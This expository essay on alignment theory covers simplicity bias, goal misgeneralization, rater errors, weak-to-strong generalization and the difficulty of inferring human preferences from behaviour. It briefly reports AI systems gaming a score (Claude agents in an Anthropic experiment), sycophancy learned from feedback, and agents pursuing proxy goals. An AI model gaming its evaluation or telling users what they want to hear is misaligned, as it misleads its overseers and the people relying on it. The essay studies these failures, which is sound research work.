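A preference for simplicity selects the wrong rule when a simpler rule fits the training data about as well as the intended one. Errors in the training labels cause a different problem. With enough data, a learner can fit the labels better by reproducing the errors than by following the intended rule. More varied examples can steer a learner away from a rule that is too simple, but more examples from the same raters make the learner more likely to copy their mistakes.

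### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but one is simpler than the rest. A single cutoff on the simple feature separates the two labels. Each complex feature has five bands of values with alternating labels, so a classifier needs four cutoffs. The standard version had one simple feature and 49 complex ones.

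The researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling removes the link between the feature and the label, so a network that depends on the feature does worse. They scored each network's outputs on a scale where 1.0 means the outputs separate the labels perfectly and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the score to 0.5, although the complex features were still enough to classify every example correctly. Shuffling all the complex features at once left the score at 1.0. In a further test with 249 complex features, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used none of them.

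The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 percent accuracy using the complex ones.

The result was the same with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not affect their results. Yet one of these networks, when trained on the photographs alone, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy.

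Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that a classifier using it alone could be at most 95 percent accurate. The complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. Even after a wide search over training settings, the networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95 percent of new examples right. Here the simplicity bias reduced accuracy without any distribution shift.

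These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) strengthened the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, by making their activation functions smoother. For one model, this raised accuracy on a shifted set of test photographs from 90.2 to 92.3 percent but lowered it from 41.2 to 26.6 percent on images subtly altered to cause mistakes. On wildlife photographs, a smaller change worked best, and one architecture did better when its bias was slightly weakened.

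### The agent that ran past the coin

A simple proxy can also replace an intended goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

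"Get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training levels equally well, just as "act if B" and "act if A" fit the four training cases of the three-feature system. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some, so its coin count can be misleading. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

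When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and it did so even more when they randomized more levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

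It is not always obvious which rule is simpler. One agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color rather than shape. In the CoinRun agent, the critic, which estimates future reward, learned a different proxy from the actor, which chooses moves. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through in all 114 trials where it reached the wall.

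In all these experiments, the reward was correct, but the agents learned the wrong goals because the training levels rarely or never separated those goals from the right ones.

### Description length against fit

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of when a learner switches from a simple rule to a more accurate one. As in the compression tests by Goldblum and colleagues, the total number of bits needed to encode N labels is the L bits that describe a rule plus the bits that encode the labels using that rule.

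Some of the cost per label reflects randomness that no rule could predict. It is the same for every rule, so a comparison can leave it out. What remains is D, the average number of excess bits per example that result from the rule's own inaccuracy. The total to compare is

L + N × D.

With few examples, L matters most and a short rule is cheapest. As N grows, so does the price of inaccuracy. A longer but more accurate rule (L₂, D₂) becomes cheaper than a shorter one (L₁, D₁) when N exceeds

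(L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

If the two rules fit equally well, D₁ equals D₂ and a preference for simplicity favors the shorter rule however large N becomes. This happens in the original CoinRun levels and in the three-feature system. Moving some of the coins gives "go to the end" a penalty that grows with every level, though Marty and colleagues developed their theory for labels, not rewards.

In a test of the theory, a network had to say whether a handwritten digit in a picture was at least 5. Each digit was also colored according to one of two codes. In one code, red meant "at least 5" and green meant "less than 5", and the other code reversed the colors.

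In one experiment, color alone predicted 75 percent of the labels on pictures of digits. The shape of the digit predicted all of them but was harder to learn. Even with a perfect description of the color rule, encoding the labels would take about 0.81 more bits per example than with the shape rule. The networks relied on color when the training set was small and switched to shape when it was larger, so more data made them more robust.

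In a second experiment, the two color codes were equally common, so color alone was useless. Shape could predict only 85 percent of the labels because the other 15 percent were wrong. But color matched every label, including the wrong ones, under the code that applied to that picture, and a watermark, a column of pixels at the picture's edge, indicated which code that was. Each code had 50 watermark patterns. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine them with color to predict every label.

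The networks relied on shape when the training set was intermediate in size, then switched to the watermarks as it grew. This time, more data made them less robust, because memorized watermarks don't help with new ones. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a "robustness window", a range of dataset sizes large enough to rule out the shortcut but too small to make the more complex trick worthwhile.

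To predict where the switches would occur, they had to estimate L. They trained networks on pictures in which only one feature was informative and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network had learned that feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then varied the noise and the number of watermark patterns. Across these variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

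This strong agreement shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are available. But L here depends on how quickly the same kind of network learns, so the result doesn't show that shape is complex in any independent sense. The networks had only two hidden layers, and they shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory also assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate features, which real tasks rarely guarantee.

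The no free lunch theorem about averages applies to large datasets as much as to small ones, although Marty and colleagues mention it as a reason to expect no guarantees of generalization when data is scarce.

### An illustration with values

The same arithmetic can describe a system that learns from raters. This application goes beyond what Marty and colleagues studied, and the numbers are invented. Suppose three rules compete to explain the raters' labels:

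- A simple proxy, such as "act if the person would say thank you", takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess cost of 0.07 bits per example.
- The intended rule, "act if it benefits the person", takes 500 bits and has an excess cost of 0.05 bits per example. The cost is not zero because raters sometimes misjudge what benefits people.
- An error-copying rule also predicts the raters' systematic errors. It takes 3,500 bits and has no excess cost.

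The three-feature system received approval as an input, so "act if A" was as short as "act if B". A real system would have to work out what a rater would approve of, including the rater's mistakes, which is why the error-copying rule is so long here.

| Examples (N) | Simple proxy | Intended rule | Error-copying rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 3,500 | simple proxy |
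| 20,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,500 | tie |
| 40,000 | 2,900 | 2,500 | 3,500 | intended rule |
| 60,000 | 4,300 | 3,500 | 3,500 | tie |
| 100,000 | 7,100 | 5,500 | 3,500 | error-copying rule |

The intended rule has the shortest total description only between 20,000 and 60,000 examples, and this depends on tiny differences in accuracy. If the extra bits come entirely from yes/no labels that a rule gets wrong, and the errors look random, then 0.07 bits per label corresponds to errors on about 0.84 percent of labels, and 0.05 bits to about 0.56 percent.

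A preference for simplicity may not select the intended rule at any number of examples. Suppose the raters' errors followed a simple pattern, so that the error-copying rule took only 1,000 bits. At 10,000 examples, its total description would become shorter than the intended rule's, but the simple proxy would still have the shortest of the three. The error-copying rule would then overtake the proxy at about 12,900 examples.

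Better data can also widen the range of dataset sizes at which a preference for simplicity selects the intended rule. Suppose the developers add correctly labeled cases in which people would not say thank you for something that benefits them. If this raises the simple proxy's excess code length from 0.07 to 0.25 bits, the intended rule gives a shorter total code than the proxy at 2,000 examples instead of 20,000. Pretraining can also shift the limits of this range, since it changes how many bits each rule takes to describe.

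### Random and systematic errors

The effect of added cases depends on who labels them. In CoinRun, moving the coin helped because the game always gave the reward for the coin. Suppose the developers of the three-feature system add training cases in which benefit and approval differ, and the usual raters label them. The raters say "act" exactly when they approve, so "act if A" fits every label while "act if B" does not, and the new cases lead the system to learn the proxy. The cases would favor the intended rule only if they were labeled by someone who could recognize the benefit that the raters missed.

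If the raters' errors are random slips, they contain no pattern for the system to learn. Suppose 10 percent of yes/no labels are wrong at random. A rule that reproduces the errors has to list them, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The list shortens the description of the labels by the same amount, so there is no net saving. The correct label also remains the most common one for each kind of case, and more data makes this clearer.

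A short description can cover any number of systematic errors. If raters always prefer a confident answer to a correct but hesitant one, a learner can describe this tendency once and use it for every later label. Because the description stays the same length, it saves more bits as N grows.

Asking several raters reduces random errors but not shared ones. If five raters each make independent mistakes in 10 percent of cases, a majority vote is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10 percent of the time, even though the raters agree perfectly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can produce such errors, which quality checks based on agreement do not remove.

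Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a well-known example. Earlier research on preference data found that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore treats sycophancy as a feature of the preferences rather than a failure of the reward model that learns them. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data and ideal optimization, so real training may amplify sycophancy more or less than it predicts.

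### Do strong models correct weak supervisors?

A capable model might follow what its supervisors meant instead of copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as a stand-in for fallible human raters. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

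Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the strong model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. In one of their image experiments, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42 percent. A perfect imitator would recover nothing.

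When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to more than 40 percent when supervisor and student were closer in ability. Recovery was roughly 10 percent when the student had to learn which of two chatbot responses people preferred, the task closest to learning values from raters.

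The students also copied some of the errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, as the error-copying rule would. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. With plenty of data, the student first corrected its supervisor's labels, and further training could then make it worse.

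This copying decreased when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even those that contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the added reward raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. This method relies on the student already having a good idea of the right answers.

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of errors the supervisor made while keeping its accuracy the same. In one test, the student could reproduce the supervisor's method exactly, because the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features. The student was little more accurate than its supervisor. When the same number of errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

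In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict on each example to the prompt. This made the verdict an easily available feature, like A in the three-feature system. Average recovery dropped from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent, and to only about 5 percent with the confidence term. Current students may correct their supervisors partly because a smaller model's errors are hard to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human judgment so well that imitating human errors becomes easy.

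A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn by a linear method. Such a student learns the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the others. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the largest errors. Li and Cai also construct two situations that look identical without correct labels but require opposite decisions about which supervisor to trust more. A small number of correct labels can settle which one to trust more, and the number needed depends on how much uncertainty the other information leaves.

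A mismatch between the supervisor's training data and the student's can also cause problems. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) considered tasks where an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer, as when most pictures of cows show pastures. They varied the share of exceptions, such as cows elsewhere, separately in the examples that trained the supervisor and those it labeled for the student. With enough labels, the student always outperformed its supervisor if the shares were equal, but it could fail to do so even with unlimited labels if they differed. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved its performance.

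More recent methods recover much more of the gap in some settings. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment with two small Qwen models as supervisor and student. Two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for five days and recovered 97 percent. Anthropic also reported that the agents sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. A method tuned to one benchmark can recover nearly all of the gap there but may not work elsewhere.

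### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) uses simplicity to explain why models correct some errors in feedback and copy others. If a pretrained model has strong expectations about good behavior, good behavior may be the simplest explanation of feedback that contains a few mistakes. But when a short heuristic such as "agree with the user" explains much of the feedback, training favors the heuristic.

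A proposed remedy is to describe the evaluator in each training prompt, so that the model can learn what different evaluators reward instead of one flawed standard. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on political writing from four slanted viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. They trained some copies with prompts that named the correct viewpoint, some with no label, and some with shuffled labels. They then tested how even-handedly each copy treated opposite sides of the same topics. For this test, they gave the copies trained with correct labels the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

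In the second experiment, a small Qwen model judged whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. If all values of s were equally common, the two responses would earn the same on average, so a model that didn't know s would have no incentive to reject wrong answers. A model that knew s could learn to reject them whenever s was below 1. In the test, the label described an evaluator who was stricter than any in training and gave no credit for mere agreement.

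| Percent | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness on politics | 49.8 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 82.0 |
| False-positive rate on sums (accepting wrong answers) | 47.9 | 47.6 | 21.6 | 47.4 |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.6 |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, and the results with shuffled labels show that extra text in the prompt was not the reason. But on politics, correct labels restored less than half of the even-handedness that the slanted training had removed. Harris and colleagues' untrained model did better, though it also refused more requests. Two closely related Claude models did the writing and grading, which may have affected the scores. On the sums, six of nine training runs worked well, but the other three left the model sycophantic.

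The method's prompts also have to describe how the evaluators go wrong, and developers can't describe errors that nobody has noticed. Because the ideal evaluator never occurs in training, the training data does not determine how the model will respond to a prompt that describes one.

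## Can human values be inferred from behavior by choosing the simplest explanation?

Choosing the simplest explanation of what people do is not enough to work out what they want. Any behavior is consistent with any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and argued that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. Their argument about simplicity combines a proof with an informal case that is open to doubt.

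The problem already arises with raters, because we can call a rater's label an error only if we assume something about what the rater wanted. A rater might approve of a flattering but useless action because they want the person to benefit and misjudge the case, or because they value flattery, and the label would be the same in both cases.

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer an agent's goals from its actions. A system that only had to imitate people wouldn't need to infer their goals, but it would also imitate their mistakes. To do better than the people it learns from, a system has to distinguish their goals from how well they pursued them.

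### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, a choice of action for each situation. The planner includes everything about how the person reasons, such as biases, forgetfulness and weak will. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

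Suppose someone on a diet eats a slice of cake at a party. Here are four explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for declining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward |
| Cake-hater who always chooses the worst option | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward |
| Person with no preferences | 0 | 0 | eats the cake, whatever the rewards |
| Dieter with weak will | 0 | 1 | picks the highest reward, but takes tempting food within reach |

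All four predict that the person eats the cake, but they imply different ways to help. A cake-lover would like more cake, a dieter would like it out of sight, and a person with no preferences would not care.

More observations don't settle which explanation is right. Suppose the same person walks past the cakes in a supermarket. The dieter's explanation covers this without any change, as long as cakes on a shelf don't count as within reach. The cake-lover's explanation needs an extra reward for walking past cakes in supermarkets. That reward is odd, but it fits the behavior, and similar additions can make the explanation fit any further observation.

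Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalizes this by showing that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also shows the converse, that for every planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Behavior therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

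The original no free lunch theorems concern predictions about unseen inputs, but the observer in this theorem already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The usual defense of simplicity is that simple rules predict well, which doesn't apply here because all compatible pairs predict equally well.

A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty. To judge a reward function by the behavior, the observer needs

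P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p.

This cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of another of Hume's problems, that statements about what is don't imply any statement about what ought to be.

### How wrong an assistant could be

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that knows nothing about the reward function has little assurance that any policy is safe. They use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 on a policy's regret, which is the difference between the total reward the best policy would earn and the total this policy earns. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

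The bound can be proved by comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let H be the highest total reward that any policy can earn under R, L the lowest, and V the total earned by the assistant's policy. The assistant's regret under R is H − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −L and the assistant earns −V, so its regret is V − L. The two regrets add up to H − L, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of them is at least (H − L)/2. Choosing the R with the largest H − L gives the bound.

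Suppose an assistant must either serve cake or withhold it, and one option is worth 1 and the other −1. A wrong choice has a regret of 2. Flipping a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever option is right, and no policy guarantees less. Like the worst-case theorem for learning, this bound doesn't show how often an assistant would face such an unfavorable case.

### Three explanations built from the behavior alone

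A natural response is to prefer the simplest compatible pair. But three of the explanations in the table need nothing except the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate:

- The planner outputs π whatever the rewards are, and the reward function is zero everywhere. This is the person with no preferences.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. This is the rational cake-lover, whose only goal is to do exactly what they do.
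- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. This is the cake-hater.

The argument that these pairs are simple uses Kolmogorov complexity and has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy with one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
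2. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with another short instruction, such as "ignore the rewards and output π".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

The number of bits these instructions add depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann write c for the maximum and call a language reasonable if c is small, which excludes languages contrived to favor the right pair.

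Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds little complexity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with the behavior, so is (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. For the dieter with weak will, the reversed pair describes someone who wants to break the diet and picks the lowest reward, but takes tempting food within reach. This description replaces "highest" with "lowest" and switches the signs of the rewards. An assistant that acted on the reversed reward function would work against everything the dieter wants.

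Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for computing time might exclude the cake-lover pair, which looks slow to run because its planner has to check each action against the policy, but it wouldn't exclude the no-preferences pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't help, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the cake-lover. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then combine those pairs, using one kind of explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

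### Is the right explanation longer?

These steps do not yet show that preferring simplicity leads to a wrong explanation, because the right pair might be the shortest, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer. Even a small gap would then strongly favor the right pair under a prior that halves a pair's weight for every extra bit, since a pair 50 bits longer has less than a quadrillionth of the weight. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that any reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest one. They state this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgments about rationality, which nobody has managed to define formally.

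They argue first that human irrationality is complicated. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each product and, for instance, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, a pair implies how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the cake-lover never falls short and the cake-hater always falls short by the same amount.

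They also argue that these judgments add information that the behavior doesn't contain. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long searched without success for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior.

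The argument about extra information is the strongest of the three. If a pair determines both the policy and a detailed record of the person's biases, its length is at least roughly that of the policy plus any information about the biases that the policy doesn't determine. The complexity of a reasonable pair proves little by itself, since a human's full policy is also extremely complex and only the difference in complexity between the two matters. A long unsuccessful search is also weak evidence, because people searched for centuries before finding some short physical laws.

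How much can be inferred from a policy about the planner and reward function behind it depends on how the behavior arises. A chess program, for example, might search several moves ahead and score the resulting positions. The shortest description of its moves in every possible position is probably the program itself, which contains a search method and a scoring rule. Choosing the simplest explanation could then give roughly the right planner and reward function. If human brains separated planning from reward as cleanly, the conjecture might be false for people as well. Nobody knows whether they do, and much of human behavior looks more like a mixture of habits, drives and deliberate plans.

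The reversed pair is a problem even for the chess program. Choosing the move with the highest score gives the same moves as negating every score and choosing the lowest, and the two rules take the same space to write down. The result about reversal is therefore more secure than the conjecture, but the problem it identifies is also easier to fix, by assuming that people are not perversely irrational.

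### Assuming a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions rather than concluding that the task is hopeless. These are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that favor one compatible pair over another, and no observation could supply them. In practice, researchers most often assume a particular planner. For several planners, they have worked out mathematically how much of the reward function this assumption recovers.

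Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a noisily rational planner. It chooses every action with some probability, and the probability grows exponentially with the total reward the person can expect after that action. Even then, behavior in a single environment does not fix the reward function. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

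f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

produces exactly the observed policy. Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, λ is the amount of noise in the choices, and γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. The number v(s) turns out to be the value of being in state s, which depends on all the rewards expected from there on. With ten states and three actions, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so ten remain free.

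The free numbers reflect an ambiguity between present and future rewards. A person who eats vegetables may like the taste or expect better health. Someone with the same tastes who ignored the future would favor vegetables only for the taste. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function typically determines it up to a constant, if they discount the future differently or their actions have sufficiently different effects.

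This relies on knowing the planner, so it doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If the observer also considers the reversed planner, which makes the worst actions the most likely, then −f with that planner explains both agents just as well as f with the original. Adding more environments doesn't break the tie. Experiments that change a person's situation can therefore narrow down the reward function once the planner is fixed, but they can't identify the planner.

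It is easy to accept that people are closer to rational than to perversely irrational, but harder to accept that they are noisily rational in exactly this way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains ambiguous under three standard planners: perfect rationality and two kinds of noisy rationality. They also argue that no realistic planner will be exactly right, so the useful question is how large an error each can tolerate. For example, standard planners discount the future at a constant rate, but people's choices better fit hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward becomes disproportionately attractive when it is close. This would describe a dieter who avoids cake in the supermarket but eats it at a party. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, in which an inaccurate planner could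 cause large errors in the inferred rewards and a more accurate one reduced them.

An observer who assumes less about how a person chooses actions can infer less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who assumes only that a person learns from experience well enough for their average regret to shrink toward zero. In general, this observer can learn which action the person prefers in each state, but not how the other actions compare. An observer who assumes a noisily rational planner can estimate the full reward function with guaranteed accuracy, but such a planner has to estimate its own rewards perfectly, which people don't do.

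An observer can instead make assumptions about the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assigned a server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With these rewards and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer what the players believed about their chances with different serves. Few people would dispute that tennis players want to win, but a system that is supposed to learn people's values does not have a known goal to start from.

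The same ambiguity affects the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes a rater's choice between two answers as

log odds of choosing the first answer = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better the first answer would seem on careful reflection, β is how much attention the rater pays to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for confident answers. Suppose raters choose a correct but hesitant answer over a confident wrong one 30 percent of the time, which gives log odds of about −0.85. Perhaps they really prefer the wrong answer, with Δ = −0.85, β = 1 and no default tendency. Or perhaps the correct answer is better by 1, they pay half attention, and a default tendency of −1.35 outweighs it.

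Xing proves that any reward function can fit any such data, given suitable default tendencies. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, because with β = 0 the labels reflect only habit, as they would for a person with no preferences. If the observer rules out default tendencies, the majority choice in each pair shows which answer is better, but not by how much. In the example, though, that assumption would lead the observer to conclude that the confident wrong answer is better.

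### Mistaking means for ends

An assumed planner that is only slightly wrong can lead to the worst possible behavior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, demonstrate this with an environment of three states:

- A waiting state has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- A preparation state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
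- The goal has a large reward M and leads straight back to the waiting state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete a round and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose a learned reward function is right about the waiting state and the goal but gives the preparation state a reward of 1, because preparing leads to something good. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the preparation state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore prepares forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

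Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for this environment. They consider learned reward functions that mix the true reward r with the value V of each state, in the proportions

(1 − β) × r + β × V.

(This β is unrelated to Xing's measure of attention.) If the share β stays above some fixed level, however small, the agent ends up with −1 per step when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

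A standard method of learning from comparisons can cause this mixing. It assumes that people compare two short clips of behavior by adding up the rewards within each. But people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, so a clip that ends one step from success looks good to them. If people judge single-step clips this way and data is unlimited, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods make a related assumption by tacitly treating the person as shortsighted.

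In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function learned from people. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist whose learned reward function gives it credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for one minute. The therapist could collect this reward forever by repeating the exercise, and never move on to the longer periods that would cure the patient.

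The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real cases. They expect problems where the best outcomes can't recur often and a useful but unrewarding step is easy to repeat. Many environments lack these properties, and a slightly wrong planner may do little damage in them.

### What people say about their own mistakes

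People also comment on what they have done. The morning after the party, the dieter may say "I shouldn't have eaten that," which seems to identify the right explanation at once.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, however, speech is another action that the policy already includes. The cake-lover's reward function can give 1 to eating the cake and 1 to expressing regret the next day. The expression of regret is evidence about the dieter's goals only if the observer assumes that such remarks are usually true. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar point about records of any length. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, a procedure's probabilities of choosing correctly in each world add up to at most 1, so it fails at least half the time in at least one of them. Reliable statements of preference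 can distinguish the worlds, but the records cannot establish that the statements are reliable.

The essay *normative assumptions regret* tests how much this assumption helps in inferring values. In its example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. If expressions of regret are accurate, the person prefers the sword. But this still allows for a perversely irrational person who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails at lying.

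An observer learns more by watching whether the person tries to get the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then says they are happy with it looks rational. To keep the perverse reading, the observer would need a planner that is perverse about speech but rational about swords, and a preference for simplicity counts against that. Simplicity can therefore be useful once a normative assumption is in place, but it is less useful when the assumption needs exceptions, such as one for people who thank a beloved relative for an unwanted present.

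Asking people which of their statements are sincere does not remove the need for an assumption, because their answers are also statements. Another essay, *Normative assumptions*, uses anchoring to show the assumptions people make in such judgments. If a buyer offers more after hearing a high random number, almost everyone would call this a bias. If the buyer offers more because the seller was polite, opinions may differ, and if the exchange is broadcast to the public, paying more can look sensible. The change in behavior could be the same in all three cases, but people judge it differently depending on whether they think the circumstances should matter.

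The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions beyond simplicity. The designers' task is therefore more realistic, because they don't have to invent the assumptions from nothing. But when designers correct an apparent error in a system's inferences about what people want, they may be adding their own view of what counts as a mistake.

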